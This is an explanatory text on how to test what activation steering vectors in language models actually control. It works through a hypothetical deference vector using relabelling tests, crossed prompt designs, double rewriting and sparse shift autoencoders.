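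Benchmarks can mislead even when the factors being compared seem well matched. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) simulated 100,000 observations with a hidden factor identical to a measured one. An informal benchmark against the measured factor still underestimated the sensitivity parameters, while a formal correction recovered them. McClean and colleagues also note that dropping one factor from the data may change little because similar factors carry much of the same information. If the team drops a count of friendly words but keeps a count of exclamation marks, it may underestimate the influence of warmth. Dropping related factors together reduces this problem.

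The benchmark is also an estimate. If the effect of formality could be anywhere from 6 to 14 points, a Γ of 5 caps the warmth effect at somewhere between 30 and 70 points. The lower bound for deference could then be anywhere from 0.18 down to 0.02.

The influence of a measured factor does not bound the influence of an unmeasured one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that inferring one from the other requires a strong assumption that the two are interchangeable. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) reports that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding and is most useful when researchers already know a good deal about which factors matter.

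### Are these choices arbitrary?

A critic could object that the team's conclusion depends on the cap it chose. With a cap of 0.5 on the warmth effect, deference clearly raises agreement, but with a cap of 0.8 the range of possible effects includes zero. Benchmarking doesn't remove this freedom, because researchers could choose a comparison that makes their result look robust, as McClean and colleagues admit. If the invented team compared warmth with a feature that changes agreement by only one point, it could report that warmth would need an effect 75 times as large to explain the result away.

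The best reply is that reporting a single number involves the same choice without stating it. Someone who reports the full 30 points as the effect of deference has assumed that warmth contributed nothing. Manski sees no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so this explanation needs support even if it is the simplest. He also objects to the idea that scientists must pick one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence, since they could report what follows from each.

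Instead of picking a cap, the team can publish the equation d = 0.30 − 0.4w and let readers insert their own value for warmth, w. Under additivity, deference raises agreement as long as w is below 0.75. This threshold doesn't depend on the cap, and people who disagree about whether w could be that large know to measure w.

This answers the charge that the team rigged its result, but it doesn't make any particular cap credible, and the threshold still assumes that the effects of deference and warmth add. If they also interact, deference raises agreement only if 0.4w + i is below 0.30, where i is the interaction. If w is 0.5, an interaction of 10 points is enough to reduce the effect of deference to zero, so the team should state a limit for the interaction as well as for warmth.

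## Changing the answer format to find out what a direction controls

The invented team could identify warmth as a rival explanation by rereading its own prompts. Other rival explanations come from the format of the questions. For example, if the same multiple-choice letter always marks the deferential answer, the vector also includes that letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, check for this by keeping the direction, layer and strength fixed and changing only how the answers are labelled.

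### Three explanations and one relabelling

Gao and colleagues' main dataset is NormBank, a collection of judgements about how people should behave in particular settings. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The model reads a scenario and classifies the behaviour as A (taboo), B (normal) or C (expected). Gao and colleagues build their directions from matched scenarios, using activations at the last token before the answer. Subtracting the activations for taboo scenarios from those for expected ones gives a direction that should move the model from "taboo" towards "expected", and therefore also from A towards C.

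There are three explanations for such a shift:

- **Meaning.** The direction favours whichever option currently stands for "expected".
- **Identifier index.** It favours the third identifier, whatever that stands for. The third identifier is C in the set A/B/C, Z in X/Y/Z and 3 in 1/2/3.
- **Row position.** It favours whatever is printed on the third line.

With the original labels, all three predict a gain for C. Now suppose that the researchers keep the direction but print the options like this:

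| Row | Identifier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | normal |
| 2 | X | expected |
| 3 | Y | taboo |

We can now tell from the model's answers whether the direction follows meaning, index or row. If it follows meaning, X ("expected") gains on Y ("taboo"). If it follows the index, Z gains on X, the first identifier. If it follows the row, Y gains on Z.

### Results on NormBank

Gao and colleagues scored each effect as the change in the log-odds of one option over another, minus the change that random vectors of the same length produced. They averaged over four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and three directions, one for each pair of labels. With the original labels, the average effect was 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other option by about 100.

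Three meanings can go with three letters in six ways, so there are five alternatives to the original:

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
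| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The old letter scores higher than the meaning in every row. The direction probably carries some meaning too, despite the −0.33 in the second row, where the two scores share letters. For the taboo-to-expected direction, that row compares C with A to score the letter, and A with B to score the meaning. A direction that only raised C and lowered A by the same amount would also lower A relative to B, so a letter score of 3.00 would come with a meaning score of −1.50. The actual meaning score is well above that.

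We can estimate how much of the original gain came from the letters by assuming that the letter and meaning effects add, that each raises one option as much as it lowers another, and that each is equally strong for all three pairs of labels. Averaged over the five relabellings, the letter effect is then about 3.6 and the meaning effect about 1.0. Their sum, 4.6, matches the effect under the original labels. On this estimate, almost four fifths of the gain came from the letters.

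### The factorial test

In those relabellings A was always on the first line, so the effects of letter and row could not be separated. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the six mappings with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, and applied the resulting 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conditions to 1,536 test pairs. Using every combination also removes the overlap between the scores, because a pure letter effect raises the meaning score under some mappings and lowers it under others, and these changes average out.

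| Model | Meaning | Identifier index | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index has the largest effect in three models, and meaning has the largest effect in Qwen. Most of the index effect comes from the letters A, B and C themselves, so "index" only loosely describes what the direction follows. In Mistral, the index effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Gao and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that a model represents an abstract index.

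Relabelling may confuse the models. Without steering, they classified only 47% to 51% of scenarios correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. To check that the models understood the labels, Gao and colleagues asked each one questions such as which identifier means "taboo", and excluded the 10 of 72 combinations of model, mapping and identifier set that failed. They also repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs that models had classified correctly under all six A/B/C mappings. On those pairs, the index effect still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43, compared with 0.58 on all pairs.

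### The output-sensitive component

Only a small part of the vector produces the letter effect. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues used the Jacobian to calculate which small change to the activation would most raise one letter's score relative to another's. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of this sensitivity. The researchers then split the steering vector into a component within those directions and a remainder at right angles to them.

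When a vector is split into two perpendicular parts, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The vector (3, 7), for example, has a squared length of 9 + 49 = 58, and its first entry accounts for 9/58 of that, or about 15%. If the output responds only to the first entry, (3, 0) has the same effect as (3, 7). Similarly, the output-sensitive component of the real vectors had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the index effect, while the remainder had 84.6% and kept 1.0%.

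The researchers chose the directions that most affect the letters' scores, so almost any effect on the choice of letter would pass through them, including one that followed meaning. This makes the 96.3% less surprising. Splitting the vector shows how little of it affects the answer, but only relabelling shows what that part follows. Removing that part did not reveal a hidden meaning effect either, since the remainder moved the meaning score by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the full vector.

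The choice of layer matters more in practice. The main test steered at about 75% of each model's depth. When Gao and colleagues repeated it at 50%, with vectors of the same length, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the index effect. The index effect was larger only from 62.5% onwards. Steering usually works best earlier than 75%. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 of 32. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched four models for the best layers and chose ones between about 35% and 70% of the depth. The NormBank figures may therefore overstate the index effect of a typical steering vector.

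### Tasks and models that favour meaning

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday actions that people judged bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was positive under all five relabellings and always larger than the index effect. The difference may come from the steering setup rather than the subject matter. In this test, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at about half depth, where letters had also mattered less on NormBank. The steering strength and the way of forming pairs also differed between the two datasets.

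The MNLI dataset asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same layers and strength as for NormBank, the effect of steering on average again followed the index rather than the meaning under all five relabellings. In Qwen, however, it followed the meaning under all five. Qwen was also fairly good at the task before steering, with 61% to 83% accuracy, compared with 36% to 45% for Mistral. Perhaps a direction can't capture a judgement that the model barely makes. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma was right about 65% of the time and the effect of steering it still followed the index.

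Results vary so much that a researcher can't assume whether a new direction follows the answer letters or the meaning of the answers. Changing the answer format takes little enough work to do for every new direction, because it reuses the same questions and doesn't require computing another direction.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores

Passing the relabelling test doesn't guarantee that a direction works outside multiple choice. Braun notes that most evaluations of steering use multiple-choice questions and that the effects of steering on open-ended text remain understudied. Gao and colleagues compared the two formats using the directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2. They generated 918 open-ended responses, and three language models scored each from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour. On a sample of 180 responses,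 the median of the three scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores.

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice change, 7B and 13B models | Open-ended change, average of both models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 and +3.81 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | +2.80 and +3.76 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 and −0.66 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the signs are comparable. Hallucination rose in both formats, although most of the open-ended rise came from the larger model (+2.72, compared with +0.29 in the smaller one). The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on open-ended ones. Sycophancy rose only in open-ended answers.

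When Gao and colleagues exchanged A and B, the hallucination and refusal directions kept 94% to 110% of their multiple-choice effect, so they followed the meaning of the answers. The letters therefore don't explain why the refusal direction changed multiple-choice answers but not open-ended ones. This mismatch was already visible in Panickssery and colleagues' own figures for the 7B model, where adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing option from 74% to 89% but left the open-ended refusal score at 4.62 out of 10.

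Raj ran a similar comparison on four models, with a language model scoring 828 open-ended responses from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Raj's results for sycophancy and refusal agree with those from Llama 2, but hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Damage to the text could explain this, because Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination. Raj had restricted the steering strengths to limit losses on standard benchmarks, but still had to exclude five sets of hallucination responses because a steered response never ended. Raj also didn't check the scores against human ratings, so the disagreement over hallucination remains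 unresolved.

### What relabelling leaves together

Relabelling the answer options separates explanations that predict different answers under the new labels. It can't separate deference from warmth, because either one would raise agreement whichever label the "agree" option has. It also can't separate these two from any other explanation that follows the meaning of the answer.

One such explanation is that a vector strengthens whatever preference the model already has. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built vectors for Gemma-3-4B by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. Each vector pushed the model towards the answer it already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. Yu and colleagues found this by separating the questions according to the model's initial preference. Giving the answers new letters would not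 have revealed it, since the model can still prefer the same answer under a new letter.

A vector may also push a model towards one answer regardless of the question. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions, such as the one between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". A steering vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the types of question that the model got wrong. When they applied it to valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly reported a contradiction in 298 of 500 cases. The vector had made the model say "contradiction" more often without making it better at finding contradictions.

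### A test for the invented experiment

The invented team built its vector from descriptions of assistants, not from answer letters, so the vector can't be reproducing a letter that marked the target answer in training. Adding it could still make the model more likely to say "yes" or pick the first option. Balancing the training pairs wouldn't rule this out. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter or word ("yes" or "no") marked the target answer, but their vectors still worked better for some letters and words than for others. The invented team should therefore report the result for each format as well as the average.

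A suitable test is to ask the model about the same false claims in two ways: "Is the user right?" and "Is the user mistaken?" Agreeing with the user means answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Researchers also vary which letter stands for "yes" and which option comes first, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 formats. They run every format with and without steering, using the same vector, layer and strength across formats.

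Suppose that steering raises agreement from 30% to 60% when agreeing means "yes", but only from 30% to 40% when it means "no". If the effects of agreement and of the word "yes" add, then

agreement + yes = 30 points
agreement − yes = 10 points

so the vector adds 20 points through agreement and 10 through a preference for "yes". For these questions, the equation for the effect of deference becomes d = 0.20 − 0.4w instead of d = 0.30 − 0.4w. If the warmth effect, w, is between 0 and 0.5, the range for deference falls from [0.10, 0.30] to [0.00, 0.20].

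Control questions can check for the preference for "yes". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added concept vectors while a model answered unrelated questions to which it normally said "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated this result, but found many more "yes" answers to absurd questions that were closer to the original task. The team's controls should therefore resemble its test questions. For example, the team could ask whether Sydney is the capital of Australia without mentioning any user. If steering also increases "yes" answers to that question, deference to a user can't be the reason.

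The existing figures also count against the explanation that the vector only makes the model less certain. With two options, a loss of certainty would pull agreement on each question towards 50%, so it could not raise the average to 60%. To test whether the vector amplifies existing preferences, the team can compare its effect on questions where the unsteered model usually agrees and questions where it usually disagrees.

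Warmth remains a possible explanation, and the team needs a second vector to test it. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes building vectors for two competing concepts with the same method and using each as the control for the other. The team could build a warmth vector the same way it built the deference vector, then measure its effect on agreement. If the warmth vector raised agreement as much as the deference vector did, the team would have no good reason to attribute the 30 points to deference.

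## Collecting pairs that separate the concept from what accompanies it

A warmth vector could have the same flaw as the deference vector, because warmer prompts may also be more deferential. The hypothetical team can avoid this problem by writing a second set of pairs in which the deferential prompts are slightly curt and the prompts about checking claims are slightly friendly. The deferential prompt in each pair is again one unit more deferential than the other prompt, but it is now 0.2 units less warm instead of 0.4 units warmer. Suppose steering with the new vector raises agreement from 30% to 45%.

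### Two sets of pairs and two unknowns

If the effects of deference and warmth add, the two sets give

d + 0.4w = 0.30
d − 0.2w = 0.15

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6w = 0.15, so w is 0.25 and d is 0.20. Deference accounts for 20 of the original 30 points and warmth for the other 10.

Two sets of pairs can separate the effect of deference from that of warmth only if their shifts in the two traits are not proportional. If the second set doubled both shifts, to two units of deference and 0.8 of warmth, its equation would be the first one multiplied by two and would add no information. Nearly proportional shifts add some information, but the estimate is imprecise. Suppose both sets shift deference by one unit, with 1,000 independent responses in each condition and separate unsteered runs for each set. The margin of error on the deference effect is then about 3 points if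 the warmth shifts are 0.4 and −0.2, but 21 points if they are 0.4 and 0.3.

The team also has to know how much warmth shifts in each set, perhaps by asking people to rate the warmth of each prompt. The deference effect d depends only on the ratio between the two warmth shifts, so if the raters' scale is wrong by the same factor in both sets, w changes but d stays at 0.20. If the raters can only place the second shift between −0.1 and −0.3, d is between 0.18 and 0.21.

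Additivity matters more. If deference and warmth interact by up to 10 points in either direction in each set, d could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. But the team can drop this assumption by combining the vectors instead of the effects. In the earlier three-entry example, the deference direction was (2, 0, 0) and the warmth direction was (0, 5, 0), so the two sets give the vectors (2, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0). One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is

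⅓ × (2, 2, 0) + ⅔ × (2, −1, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

which is pure deference. If concepts combine linearly in the activations and warmth is the only off-target difference, the measured effect of this vector is the concept-only effect. A result far from 20 points would show that the effects of deference and warmth don't add. The team could get the same vector by pooling the pairs, with two from the second set for every one from the first.

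Each further off-target difference adds an unknown and requires another set. If formality also differed systematically, the team would need three.

### Minimal pairs

It is simpler to keep off-target differences out of the pairs in the first place. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used a template to write pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. The two sentences differ only in the last word, so they are easy to write and check.

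Prompts that differ by one word can still differ in several concepts, and longer prompts make errors more likely. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from pairs such as "young woman" and "old man". Steering an image generator with it changed people's gender as well as their age. The remedy was to have a language model write balanced pairs and to use only the tokens relevant to the concept.

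Better pairs would reduce the warmth shift in the invented team's data. Suppose careful editing brings it to between −0.05 and 0.05. If one unit of warmth changes agreement by at most 50 points, the remaining shift can distort the result by at most 2.5 points, compared with 20 points in the original set. The team would still need an upper limit on the effect of warmth, but that limit could be much looser.

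The balance of topics in a dataset can matter as much as the wording of each pair. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested ten concepts on data with a natural mix of topics and on data where about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. On the skewed data, the steering score of one method based on averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.85 with the topic direction, so they mostly carried the topic. Subtracting each vector's component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

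Removing the topic direction works only if that direction has been identified correctly. It also removes part of the concept if the topic and concept directions are not at right angles, so data balanced by topic are preferable where researchers can get them.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of the target concept and the off-target one. The team would write four versions of each prompt:

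| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferential** | A friendly assistant who trusts the user to know best | A brisk assistant who trusts the user to know best |
| **Checks claims** | A friendly assistant who checks the user's claims | A brisk assistant who checks the user's claims |

The deference direction is the average of two differences in activations between deferential and non-deferential prompts, one for the warm pair and one for the cool pair. Warmth is the same on both sides of each difference, so it cancels. Comparing warm with cool prompts at each level of deference gives a warmth direction from the same four prompts.

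The design also checks the linear assumption. If deference has a single direction, the difference between the warm prompts should match the difference between the cool ones, apart from sampling error. If the two clearly don't match, the team has two deference directions and should report the effect of each.

With separate vectors for deference and warmth, the team can measure the interaction instead of setting a limit for it. Suppose that agreement is 30% without steering, 50% with the deference vector, 40% with 0.4 times the warmth vector and 60% with both. The interaction is

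60 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 0

so the effects add at these strengths. If agreement with both vectors were 70%, there would be an interaction of 10 points.

A crossed design fails if one of the four combinations is missing. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a dataset of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for beards and neckties were nearly the same, and steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair. Adding photographs of women in neckties would help, while adding more photographs from the same source would help little.

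Sometimes the model's behaviour provides no examples of a combination. Yuan and Vlachos built their vector by comparing successes with failures, but on contradictions their model succeeded only when it answered "contradiction" and failed when it answered "entailment", so the vector captured a preference for one label. One remedy they list is to balance the successes and failures by class, but this is impossible if a class contains only failures. Another is to swap the labels in the template, which creates the missing combinations.

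### Rewriting each text twice

Writing four versions of every prompt by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to turn one version into another. The model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cancels out some of these changes by rewriting each text twice. The paper studies reward models, which score responses and which developers use to train language models. It aims to measure how much an attribute of a response, such as positive sentiment, changes its score.

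Write R(y) for the score of a response y, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) for versions rewritten to have or lack the attribute. If y has the attribute, the obvious comparison is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). But this compares an original with a rewrite, so it includes the effect of every typo that the rewriter corrected. RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If y lacks the attribute, the comparison is

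R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The method averages each kind of difference and weights the two averages by the share of responses that have or lack the attribute.

Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changed its score, which it should not. They scrambled the spelling of some words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the spelling and raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

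The method rests on two assumptions:

- **The rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** It is as likely to correct typos when making a text positive as when making it negative.
- **The side effects add to the score.** Correcting typos changes the score by the same amount whether the text is positive or negative.

Under these assumptions, side effects contribute the same expected amount to both texts in a comparison, so subtracting cancels it. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased and converges to the true effect as the sample grows.

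Suppose a rewriter corrects typos only when it makes a text positive. Every original has typos, which lower its score by two points, and positive sentiment raises the score by one point. Rewriting a positive original twice produces a negative text with typos and then a positive text without them, so the two rewrites differ by three points. Rewriting a negative original twice produces a positive text without typos and then a negative text without them, so the two rewrites differ by one point. If half of the originals are positive, the estimated effect of positive sentiment is two points, twice the true effect.

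### How well double rewriting works

As the share of misspelled words rose in the vowel test, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews both became more negative.

A second test used a sentiment classifier whose output should not depend on length. Reber and colleagues sorted reviews into four groups by length and sentiment, then changed the mix in steps. The first mix had 2,287 reviews from each group, and the last had 4,574 long positive reviews, 4,574 short negative reviews and none from the other two groups. The plain comparison changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate barely moved. Rewriting helps because it creates the short positive and long negative reviews that the last mix lacks.

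On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger estimates for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent preference for long responses may come from the evaluation data. RATE is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

To test whether the rewriter's errors cancel, they suggest changing the correlations in the data and seeing whether the estimate moves. This would expose a rewriter that corrects typos in only one direction, because its error depends on which originals have typos. It would miss a rewriter that adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text positive and removes them whenever it makes a text negative, because every comparison would include the effect of the exclamation marks, whatever the originals looked like.

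Errors of this second kind occur. In one published example, a response lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for someone. To make it negative, the rewriter changed "is able to" to "is unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite brought it back to 0.109. The score probably fell less because of sentiment than because the response no longer answered the question, and rewriting twice does not remove this effect.

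### Double rewriting for activation pairs

Reber and colleagues apply RATE to scores, and using it to build concept directions would be a new application. The team would replace the score R with the activation h and average

h(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − h(Re(x, 0))

over many prompts x that start out deferential, with the matching formula for the rest. The second assumption would then have to hold for thousands of entries instead of one score. This seems optimistic, given Robertson and colleagues' finding that the direction of activation differences depends heavily on the particular question and instruction.

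Double rewriting may also have only a small advantage over ordinary synthetic pairs. When one language model writes both texts in a pair, its general habits already appear on both sides and cancel out. Double rewriting helps mainly when one side of each pair is a real text, such as a user's prompt.

Using a language model to rewrite the prompts is also unlikely to solve the problem of warmth. A model that makes a prompt more deferential will probably make it warmer too, and cooler when it reverses the change. This breaks the first assumption in the same way as the exclamation marks. The team could instead tell the model to keep the tone fixed, have raters measure the remaining shift in warmth, and use the result as one of its two equations. A second set of pairs, produced with a different instruction, could supply the other.

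### Learning from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

All of these designs require the team to suspect that warmth accompanies the concept. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues designed sparse shift autoencoders for pairs in which several concepts change and nobody has recorded which ones.

An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into a list of numbers, called the code, and rebuild the input from it. Here, the input is the difference between the two activations in a pair. The decoder multiplies each number in the code by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the rebuilding error while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the code, so the network learns to rebuild each difference from as few directions as possible. Ideally, each learned direction matches one concept.

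The theory first needs three assumptions:

- **Linear representation.** The activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, as in the mixture formula above.
- **Injectivity.** Different combinations of concept changes always produce different changes in the activation. This fails if warmth and deference point the same way, or if more concepts vary than the activation has entries.
- **Span.** The pairs contain enough independent combinations of changes. If warmth always rises by exactly 0.4 units per unit of deference, the pairs cover one combination instead of two.

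There is some theoretical support for the assumption of linear representation. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, show that, under certain conditions, training a model to predict the next token gives it activations of approximately the form

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where p(c | x) is the list of probabilities of each combination of concepts given the text x, and A and b are constants. Like the assumption itself, this result concerns the final layer.

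The first of two propositions is that, under the three assumptions, a network that rebuilds every difference perfectly recovers the concept directions up to an invertible linear mix. This is too weak for steering, because the learned vectors can still mix concepts. The invented team's two vectors, (2, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 0), each mix deference and warmth, yet a network that learned them would rebuild any change in the two concepts with zero error.

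### Why sparsity helps, and when it can't

Limiting the number of non-zero entries can rule out such mixtures. Suppose that deference alone changes in a third of the pairs, warmth alone in another third, and both in the rest. With the pure directions, the network needs one number for each pair in the first two groups and two for each pair in the last, an average of 1.33. With the mixed directions, even a change in deference alone takes two numbers, because

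(2, 0, 0) = ⅓ × (2, 2, 0) + ⅔ × (2, −1, 0)

The average is then 2. A limit of 1.33 excludes the mixed directions and leaves the pure ones.

The second proposition generalises this and adds a diversity assumption. For any two concepts, some pairs must change the first but not the second, and others must do the reverse. The sizes of the changes must also vary freely, so that two concepts don't always change in a fixed ratio when they change together. The network then recovers each concept direction up to order and scale.

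If deference and warmth change together in every pair, a sparsity limit cannot distinguish the pure directions from mixed ones. The limit must be two numbers per pair to allow the pure directions, and this also allows the mixed ones. If deference and warmth always change in the same ratio, the network can describe every pair with one number by learning the mixture as a single direction, so sparsity favours the mixture over the pure directions.

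The diversity assumption allows concepts to be correlated, and it doesn't require pairs that differ in only one concept. With five concepts, every pair could differ in four of them, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs.

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) reach a similar condition for datasets filtered for particular concepts, such as images of red objects. For every two concepts, they require a dataset filtered for the first and not the second. It typically takes n + 2 datasets, including an unfiltered one, to recover n concepts.

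Recovering directions up to order and scale doesn't show which concept each one represents, so someone has to steer with each direction and read the results. It also doesn't fix the size or sign of a unit, so the team would have to decide what counts as one unit of deference before it could state an effect.

### Recovery on real language data

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues measured recovery by matching the learned numbers to the known concept labels and averaging the absolute correlations, so that 1 is a perfect score. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

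| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or German, correlated | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The second and third rows are the fairest tests, because more than one concept varies and the researchers know which ones. The theory predicts the large lead with correlated concepts, but these datasets contain only 100 to 200 pairs of single words, and the lead mostly disappears on full sentences. For sycophancy, the concept closest to deference, the trained classifier scored much higher. In the smaller Pythia-70M model, the new method scored 0.43 on sycophancy, below the 0.49 of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

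The classifier could have reached its perfect score without isolating sycophancy. If every sycophantic answer were also warmer than its partner, a direction that represented only warmth could match the labels just as well.

The experiments also depart from the theory. The second proposition requires the right number of concepts and the right limit on non-zero entries, which nobody knows for ordinary text. In their main language experiments, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues made the code as long as the activation. In a separate test, recovery was between 0.93 and 0.99 when the code's length matched the number of concepts, but between 0.69 and 0.76 when the code was longer. But steering accuracy improved with the longer code, so a higher recovery score doesn't guarantee better steering.

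A follow-up paper, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to the parts of an existing steering vector. It compared activations on medical research questions with activations on general instructions, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences, with 16 directions, about four of them active at a time. In one Qwen model, the autoencoder split the medical contrast into cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

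The researchers steered with each part and with the ordinary average difference, and had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each response. The names were more similar to each other for the parts (average similarity of 0.33 to 0.46) than for the average difference (0.14 to 0.21). On a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe responses, the average difference was more consistent than the parts in one of four settings. Language models had filtered the parts beforehand, which explains some of the improvement.

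Hiramatsu and colleagues say they use "disentanglement" to mean finding consistent and interpretable features, not recovering the true factors. They are right to be cautious, because a vector that always added both deference and warmth would also have a consistent effect.

### Choosing a design

The designs differ in what they would do for the invented team's estimate:

| Design | Main cost | Main assumption | Effect on the range for deference |
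|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Careful writing and checking | Little warmth remains | Possible distortion falls from 20 points to 2.5, with a 50-point cap on warmth |
| Two sets with different warmth shifts | A second set and warmth ratings | The ratio of the shifts is known | A single value, or 0.10 to 0.30 with interactions of up to 10 points |
| Crossed design | Four versions of each prompt | Every combination can occur | No cap on warmth needed, and the interaction becomes measurable |
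| Double rewriting | Two rewrites per text | Side effects are the same in both directions | Removes general habits of the rewriter, but probably not warmth |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Varied pairs and 5 to 45 minutes of training | Each concept sometimes changes without each of the others | No range by itself, but may reveal differences nobody suspected |

The crossed design is the better choice for a team that already suspects warmth. It takes only twice as much writing as ordinary pairs, and it tests two assumptions behind the other designs, namely that deference has one direction and that its effect adds to that of warmth. An autoencoder is more useful earlier, for finding candidates to test in the next crossed design. Its guarantee depends on properties of the pairs that the team can't check without knowing the concepts, so it would be unwise to base a published range on it.

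Some differences can't be varied independently of the concept because they are part of it. An assistant who trusts the user to know best will tend to accept what the user says, and nobody can write a prompt that keeps the trust but removes every tendency to agree. Reber and colleagues face the same problem with helpfulness, which can include extra information or clearer wording depending on the instruction to the rewriter, so they recommend stating the intended change in that instruction. The invented team would have to decide whether readiness to agree is part of deference before writing its pairs, because the 20 points would mean something different in each case.

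## Extending a result to untested prompts and strengths

The hypothetical team measured its 30 points on one set of questions at one strength. Anyone who uses the vector will meet other questions and may want another strength. The arithmetic that the Minneapolis study used to bound the share of homeless men who had found a home also works for untested prompts.

### A bound for the missing prompts

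Suppose the test questions are a random sample from the kinds of prompt that make up 80% of a product's use. Call the effect on the other 20% e. The overall effect is then

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × e = 0.24 + 0.2e

A change in a rate lies between −1 and 1, so the overall effect is between 0.04 and 0.44. If the tested prompts represented less than 77% of use, the team could not say whether the vector raises agreement overall. The 80% figure therefore needs as much evidence as the 0.30. If the team could only place the share between 70% and 90%, it would have to report a range of −0.09 to 0.51.

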